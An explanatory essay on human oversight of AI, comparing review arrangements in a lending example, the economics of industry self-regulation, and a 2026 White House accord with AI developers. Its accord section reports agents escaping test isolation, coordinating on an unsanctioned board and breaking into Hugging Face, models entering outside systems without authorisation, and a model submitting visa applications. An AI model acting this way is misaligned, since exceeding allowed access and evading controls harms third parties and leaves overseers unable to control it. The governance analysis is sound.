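# Company self-regulation of AI and the missing standard for human oversight

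## What human oversight of AI can mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can step in, so as to reduce the risks of its use. Companies that use AI for loans or job applications often assure the public that a person oversees it. Some laws require oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. It is much less clear what those people must do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) finds that ideas of oversight still lack a common foundation, that the roles are unclear, and that the steps for putting oversight in place are opaque. Companies therefore mostly decide for themselves what oversight involves.

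### A lender with 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose a lender's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a day, and reviewing one properly takes a person two minutes. The lender tells its customers that "a human is in the loop". That statement could describe at least four arrangements.

The system might only propose decisions, which a person must approve before they go out. It might decide most applications alone and refer the doubtful ones, say 5%, to a person to decide. It might decide everything, with an employee reading a random 1% of the files the next day. Or it might decide everything while a supervisor watches a dashboard of volumes, refusal rates and alerts, with a button to halt the system.

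| Arrangement | Decisions a person examines | Reviewer hours a day | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | 10,000 | 333 | Any single wrong decision, before it reaches the applicant | Errors that the reviewer fails to notice |
| Review of flagged decisions | 500 | 17 | Wrong decisions among the cases held back | Confident mistakes in the other 9,500 |
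| 1% sample afterwards | 100 | 3.3 | Repetition of a fault, once someone has found it | Any of that day's wrong decisions |
| Supervisor at a dashboard | None as a matter of routine | 8 (one shift) | The remainder of a visible breakdown, such as a surge in refusals | Single errors that leave the totals looking normal |

Having a person approve each decision looks like the safest form of oversight, but it is also the easiest to reduce to a formality. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 loan applications would take about 42 people working eight hours without a break. A lender that hires five people, who would have 14 seconds per application, can still say publicly that a person approves every one. In the comparison in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this in-the-loop control is the strongest arrangement and the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping as volumes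 rise. The two-minute figure is also only a guess. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence.

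Reviewing only the flagged cases cuts the work by 95%, but oversight then depends on the system flagging the right cases. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often bad at detecting their own limits. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. For example, an application with contradictory income records should go to a human reviewer, but whether it does depends on a rule someone wrote in advance.

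Sampling takes little work and finds common faults quickly, but it is bad at finding rare ones. If a fault wrongly refuses 20 applicants a day, a 1% sample has about an 18% chance of including any of them. On average, the fault would run for five or six days and refuse more than a hundred people before the reviewer saw an affected file, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake. The supervisor at the dashboard has to contend with the system's speed instead. Over an eight-hour day the system issues a decision roughly every three seconds, so about a hundred more go out if the supervisor takes five minutes to understand an alert and press the button.

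### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Strictly, a human is in the loop when a person must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch, and tell them apart by asking what would happen if the person were absent. Without its approvers, a lender would issue no loans, but without a supervisor who only monitors the AI, it would issue them as before.

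An influential scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if a human approves right next to one that acts unless a human vetoes the action within a short time. Baum and Laux think this ordering hides a difference in kind, and they seem right, because when the reviewer is busy or asleep, the first computer does nothing while the second goes ahead.

A human in command has the authority to decide whether, when and how the organisation uses the system. At the lender, this might be the executive who rules that the AI may not decide applications from people in bankruptcy. Retrospective review means checking all or a sample of the AI's decisions or actions after they have taken effect. In the study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Such a review can improve later answers, but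 it comes too late to change the ones reviewed.

Sources define "human on the loop" differently. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses it to mean monitoring in real time. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses it in its guide to Article 14 to mean intervening after an action, with the possibility of reversing it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising the EU's expert group on AI, says it covers intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring of its operation. A next-day check of the lender's files, with the power to reverse decisions, could therefore count as a human on the loop under AESIA's definition but not under AI Forum New Zealand's.

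*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human in the loop is the operator who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who must authorise consequential acts. In machine learning, it is a person who supplies feedback from which the system learns. Under the machine learning usage, the lender could claim to have humans in the loop because it employs people to label training data, even if nobody there handles live applications.

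The same phrase can also come to describe a different arrangement. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the default today, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One described gradually reducing the human's role in the energy industry as confidence in the system grows.

Experts disagree about which arrangement protects people better. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses and advises against relying on later intervention, because some harms are hard to undo. For an insulin pump, for example, it says a doctor should confirm each dose the system proposes. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement is not overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared monitor outside the process may protect people more. Much depends on staffing. AESIA's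 advice suits a doctor who has the blood results and time to read them, but it would do little for an applicant whose reviewer spends 14 seconds on the file.

### Oversight and control

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to try to define human oversight. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently. Gaube and colleagues give the fuller working definition, in which oversight is a "deliberate human activity" directed at the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls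 for it.

Two parts of the definition are stricter than they might seem. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role and train the person who holds it, so an employee who happens to notice an error does not count. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so the lender could not meet this requirement by producing a staff list.

Gaube and colleagues also expect oversight to be spread over several layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. On this view, the lender's four arrangements can be combined. Checking a sample can reveal a slow drift that no approver would see in a single file, and an approver can stop a bad refusal that falls outside the sample.

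Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while the system acts, that aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work that happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and that aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid more. When oversight prevents harm, it does so by triggering a control. By these definitions, the lender's approval step is a control and the 1% sample is oversight. The dashboard is oversight that can prevent harm only because it has a control attached, the halt button.

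The classification can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or treat line and inspector as one system with a human in the loop. They accept either description, as long as management states how the supervision works and what it is for.

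The Dagstuhl usage is broader and closer to Article 14, which requires, among other things, that an overseer be able to override an output and stop the system. But the narrower distinction makes clear whether anyone could have stopped the decision in time, which the broader term obscures. Sometimes that matters little. Banks catch some fraud only after the payment, as Manheim and Homewood note, and can still reverse it. Where reversing the result is impossible or too burdensome, retrospective review alone only lets a company learn from the harm.

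### Laws, standards and company policies

The developer and the deployer share the work of oversight. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own operations. If the lender bought its software, the lender is the deployer and the software company is the provider. According to AESIA, the deployer chooses how much autonomy to allow, but the provider must build the mechanisms that make the choice possible. A lender cannot hold back doubtful applications, for example, if the software has no function for doing so. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg places the main responsibility under the AI Act on the provider, which determines the oversight measures. The deployer must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out.

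Self-regulation means that companies, individually or together, set and enforce their own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. They usually do this through company policies, which each company writes, interprets and can change itself. Laws bind companies without their consent, and courts or regulators can punish violations, though legislators often write laws in general terms. A technical standard is a published document of definitions and requirements, agreed in a standards body, that people can use to check practice. Companies mostly adopt standards by choice, but a law or contract can give a standard more force.

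A law might require the lender to have "effective" oversight of loan decisions. A standard could specify that the reviewer must see the whole file and that the lender must record how often reviewers disagree with the system. The lender's own policy might require only that a human be in the loop. Lauber-Rönsberg finds that the AI Act specifies little about technical design, and asks how technical standards could clarify the legal duties.

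Governments also publish non-binding guidance. In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance to organisations on deploying agents responsibly. AESIA likewise offers its guide as non-binding help until European standards are ready.

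### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Different people use the same labels to mean different things, so a description of what people do to oversee an AI system is more useful than a label. The answers to six questions provide most of that description.

1. Who reviews? It may be the employee who uses the system, a specialist or an outside contractor. Naming more people does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues documented oversight of a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would fall between them.

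2. Does the review come before, during or after the action? The answer fixes whether the reviewer can prevent a harm, cut it short or only repair it.

3. What share of cases does a person examine? This share is the review coverage, and in the lender's case it runs from all applications down to almost none. It also matters who selects the cases. A random draw, the system's own flags and complaints from affected people will each bring different errors to light.

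4. With what time and information? A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation has little to set against them, however many minutes the company allows.

5. With what power to change the result? Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them to do so. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, can give a first hint of such pressure. It needs care, since a low rate may reflect an accurate system or reviewers prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

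6. Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings? Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. Many passed them through without proper review, the EDPS recounts, under targets that rewarded volume. One possible check is the "forced error" that AESIA recommends: in a test environment, the system produces deliberate mistakes, and the company sees whether its reviewers catch them. The results help outsiders only if outsiders can see them. Manheim and Homewood want claims of oversight to come with public or externally reviewed documentation, because without it nobody outside the company can tell real supervision from a performance of safety.

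## The arguments for and against leaving oversight to companies

The lender's managers can find out how long a reviewer spends on each file, but its applicants and any bank that buys its loans cannot. The argument against company discretion starts from this difference and has five steps.

1. Careful oversight costs money. The lender needs about 42 people to give every application two minutes, and only five to give it 14 seconds.
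2. Outsiders cannot see the quality of the oversight. A refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone read the file.
3. One label covers both versions. "A human reviews every decision" is true of the 42 reviewers and of the five.
4. Buyers therefore cannot reward the company with the better version, because they cannot tell which company that is.
5. A company that pays for careful oversight gets little back for it, so companies drift towards the cheapest arrangement that still fits the label.

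The economic reasoning comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Sellers know how good their cars are but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars stop selling and the average falls again. The same happens at any price, so no cars are sold.

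### Two vendors with the same label

Suppose two vendors offer to screen loan applications for a bank, and both advertise that a human reviews every decision. Reviewers cost €30 an hour, so vendor A's two-minute review costs €1.00 per application and vendor B's 14-second review costs €0.12. The bank estimates that a careful review saves it €1.50 per application in complaints and lawsuits, while a hurried one saves €0.20.

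If the bank could tell the vendors apart, it might hire A at €1.25, and both would gain. It cannot, so it treats each vendor as equally likely to be the careful one and values the service at the average, 85 cents. Vendor A's service costs €1.00 to provide, so A either leaves the market or cuts its reviews to 14 seconds. Once the bank realises that only hurried reviews are left, it will pay at most 20 cents. The market has then lost a service worth 50 cents more than it cost, although neither vendor lied.

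If more than about 62% of vendors were careful, the average value would exceed €1.00 and A could stay in business. But A could still save 88 cents per application by hurrying, and the bank would not notice. Economists call it adverse selection when hidden quality drives out good sellers, and moral hazard when a seller skimps on effort that nobody can observe. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) counts both among the challenges to self-regulation.

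Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as market remedies. Vendor A could promise to compensate the bank for every wrongful refusal, which B could not afford to match. Brand names work because disappointed customers take their business elsewhere. However, somebody has to discover that the product was bad. A car buyer usually will, but an applicant may never learn that a refusal was a mistake. The applicant also did not choose the vendor. Even a bank that could measure how long the reviewers take would pay only to avoid harms that affect the bank itself.

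Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI in an interview, CIVICUS LENS's *AI Governance* (2026). In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the activity and banned the account, but did not tell the police because, in OpenAI's view, the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. People therefore did review the case, but the company's own threshold determined the outcome. OpenAI says it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. Machado objects that OpenAI can change the threshold again, that its pledge does not bind competitors, and that no independent body can review its decisions. OpenAI discloses that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Machado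 points out that the figure gives little information about the credible threats it missed or the users it wrongly flagged.

### Who takes the blame

Poor oversight costs a company even less if somebody else takes the blame for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can happen. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

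One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

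In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, had glanced down shortly before the impact. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

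Technical certification can produce the same result. As Elish explains, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can be found at fault. The lender's records could similarly show a human error when a reviewer approves a bad refusal after 14 seconds.

Three accidents chosen to illustrate a pattern cannot show how common it is, and Elish offers a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators had no way of knowing, investigators had months to trace the cause before the press took up the story, and the manufacturer got the blame. Conditions for users of AI agents look less favourable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that builders, deployers and users should share the work of oversight,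 but that it now falls almost entirely on users. Users are told in product messages to double-check the output, but the tools for doing so barely exist.

### The case for discretion

The first argument for leaving oversight to companies is that a company running an AI system every day knows which of its errors are common and which are expensive. People with this expertise are scarce, and governments struggle to hire them. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives this as one reason why industries police themselves. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, contrasts the "paperwork pushers" of the federal regulator with the inspectors of the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who were experienced plant operators and knew what to look for.

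Uses of AI differ in the human oversight they need. A doctor should probably confirm each insulin dose, but nobody needs to approve each decision a spam filter makes. A lender might reasonably spend all of its reviewers' time on the doubtful 5% of applications. A standard that covers all of these must either be vague enough to permit almost anything or divide into many detailed standards.

A detailed rule can also do damage elsewhere in the system. *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives examples from reactors. Insulation protects workers from hot pipes, but it also prevents inspectors from seeing cracks and corrosion. Security checks delayed experts who were needed during the Three Mile Island accident. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every loan could take up the time of staff who would otherwise look for patterns across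 thousands of files. If legislators or standards bodies fixed such a rule early, lenders would have to keep following it even after someone found a better method.

Standards can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a standard requires an annual audit costing €200,000. The lender, with 10,000 decisions a day, would pay about 5 cents per decision, while a competitor with 100 a day would pay about €5.50. Akerlof warned that institutions that remedy uncertainty about quality can concentrate power, with "ill consequences of their own". A weak standard may also help a careless company in court. As King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a firm accused of causing damage can point to its industry's code and argue that it followed accepted practice.

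Finally, companies already have reasons to behave, because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity and their peers can put pressure on them. King and Lenox review work by supporters of self-regulation, who believe that an industry can control its members without formal penalties by embarrassing the laggards, spreading new norms and sharing methods that work. OpenAI's conduct after Tumbler Ridge gives this view some support, since the company changed its criteria even though Canada has no binding AI law. However, it made the change after eight deaths and under pressure from the Canadian government, and it now faces 38 lawsuits.

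The point about knowledge seems to me the strongest of these arguments. It is a good reason to let companies design their own oversight, but no reason to let them keep the results to themselves.

### How organisations check AI output now

Recent surveys show a gap between policy and practice. For the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), the accounting firm EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% acknowledged that it had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline. About half of the companies piloting or deploying AI agents had not updated their governance to cover them. One result favours company discretion, however. Among organisations that put AI projects through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews went on to change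 deployment decisions.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, that gives a similar impression. More than half said their AI can act on its own, and 87% said their controls need to work better. Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) is harder to interpret, because Zapier sells automation software and its 45% combines executives who reserve human oversight for high-stakes work, which may be sensible, with those who have none. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some business leaders now use one AI to check another's output, which may catch errors but is not human oversight.

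The closest evidence on the lemons argument comes from a much smaller study, *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own networks. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, as the bank does in the example of the two vendors. Eleven complained of a lack of standards specific to AI, and 13 of a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off.

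This evidence all comes from managers and staff describing their own organisations. It supports the claims that outsiders cannot see the quality of oversight and that deadlines compete with it, but it does not show that oversight is getting worse or that companies with weaker oversight do more harm.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Older industries have a longer record of self-regulation. In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme meant to restore public trust after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to take part. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A firm could satisfy the pollution code by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called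 the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Then they compared the program's members with non-members.

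Members polluted more than their size and type of production would predict. They did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms or plants. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 progress sped up among non-members rather than members. King and Lenox also note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

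*Changing Business as Usual* is more favourable, citing later research in which executives of leading chemical firms pressed lagging firms to follow the codes. That research describes how the programme might work, but the emissions data measure its results. The industry later tightened the rules, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

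Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. Some are permanent inspectors, and others are on loan from other utilities. They spend two weeks watching how the staff work and perform in simulator exercises. INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 and reveals the grades to all the chief executives in a closed meeting. The chief executive of a utility with a site graded 4 must explain the result on the spot. The industry's insurer also sees the grades and charges better sites lower premiums.

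| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical firms | 26 utilities |
| Who checks | Each firm checks itself | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| What they check | Progress in adopting the codes | How the plant actually runs |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | All the chief executives and the insurer; the regulator, if problems are serious |
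| What a bad result can lead to | Pressure from peers | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, a shutdown |

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) judges INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' belief that a disaster at one plant would hurt them all. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how INPO changed attitudes and practices. But there were no non-members to compare, and federal inspectors were visiting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. David Lochbaum (2008) points to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a failure of INPO. Its standards are stricter than the regulator's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must have fallen below INPO's standards first, and INPO had not corrected the decline in time.

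King and Lenox attribute the difference between the two programmes to the prospect of punishment by "informed outsiders". INPO could turn to the federal regulator and had twice sent it assessments; in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King's later summary, the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Two failures in *Changing Business as Usual* fit this explanation. From 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which it ended as "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis. Electricity companies managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

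INPO had other advantages that would be hard to reproduce. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and they all needed government permission to operate. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a talk about its success and why it can't be replicated, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The handful of companies that develop the most advanced AI resemble nuclear operators in some of these respects, but the many businesses that use AI to sort loan or job applications do not. A wrongful refusal by one lender will also hardly threaten the others.

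Testing such programmes in AI is also difficult in practice. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms only because the law made plants report their emissions. A similar comparison of lenders would require figures on what share of decisions people review, how long they spend on each case and how often they override the system.

### What each argument predicts

Companies would be expected to oversee AI in different ways whichever argument is right, so variation alone is not evidence for either. Judging between them requires knowing what the variation depends on.

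If the lemons argument is right, we should expect human oversight to vary widely among companies that use the same label for it, even when their uses and risks are similar. We should also expect reviewers to get less time per case as the number of cases grows, and details of how they work to emerge mainly when a court, a regulator or a law requires disclosure. Reviewers who had little time or power would be blamed for failures. A collective promise, such as the 2026 White House accord with AI developers, would change little unless outsiders could check whether the companies keep it.

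If the argument for discretion is right, we would expect companies to oversee AI most closely where mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo. We would also expect them to tighten oversight after a lawsuit or a public failure, without waiting for a law, and to copy methods that work elsewhere. Where detailed rules exist, we would expect companies to often satisfy them on paper without catching more errors.

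The nuclear industry's record suggests a third option, in which companies design their own oversight and it works because an insurer or regulator can see the results and make companies pay for bad ones.

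## The 2026 White House accord with AI developers

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a two-page promise about how the companies will supervise their most capable AI models. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is purely self-regulation, since no law punishes a company for breaking it.

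### Who signed and what they promised

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) dates that dinner to only a week before the signing.

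Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, commit to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
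2. **An internal team.** The company empowers staff to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It too must ensure that problems get fixed.

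In Manheim and Homewood's terms, only the internal controls are "control", because only they can stop a model from doing harm. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee provide "oversight" by checking whether the controls work and pressing for repairs. None of the four layers requires a human in the loop. Software could do all of the monitoring, as long as people check the software.

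The accord also covers only what developers do with their own models. If a lender uses a signatory's model to decide loan applications, the lender can still give each reviewer 14 seconds per file.

### Earlier voluntary promises

The Biden administration had obtained similar promises three years earlier. In July 2023, companies committed in The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The model-specific commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for a second group of companies that September, closed this gap by comparing each company's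 new models with its own most advanced one.

Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023, as did every 2026 signatory except xAI. Academic researchers later scored the companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they were keeping the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have protected the files well without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from neglect using only the companies' publications.

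The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Congress has not passed such a law, and the next steps were also voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The agencies gained no power to approve or block a launch. Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The testing framework remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare what a company agreed to with what it did.

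### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Isolation was one of OpenAI's controls, and it was not working as the company intended. The accord gives the internal team and external auditor the job of finding such faults.

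In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months earlier and that the company ignored them. Executives had called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is right, some OpenAI staff saw the problem but lacked the power to make the company act. "Empower" may therefore be the most important word in the accord's commitment on the internal team, and each company decides how much power that means.

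Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

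### "Morally binding"

The signatories announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had every reason to behave because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

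Companies can police each other only if they see each other's results, as nuclear operators do through INPO's grades. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could compare audit findings at those meetings, but none of the four commitments requires them to, and a company with poor results would have little reason to share them with its competitors.

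Trump also defended self-policing with a version of the argument from expertise, saying that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very difficult to examine. This is hard to reconcile with the commitment to hire external auditors, who will have to examine the models as outsiders.

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which is one way a company can face legal consequences in the United States for breaking a public promise.

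The government has since become more involved. In October it set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force began by telling AI companies to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). This followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Incident reports could give the government some of the knowledge that made the nuclear regulator a credible threat behind INPO. But companies can report an incident only after something has gone wrong, and only if they notice it. The government is also not fully independent of the companies. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI,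 and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to election filings cited by The Straits Times.

For now, penalties are more likely to come from the courts. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and in November California sued it over allegedly inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering. These risks give the companies a reason to want good audits, but also to want audits that look good in court.

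### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the task force and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
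| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The accord's deadlines make it easier to check. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". But a company can meet every deadline without showing that its oversight is effective. It can hire an auditor and form a team quickly, and its board committee only has to "aim" to meet.

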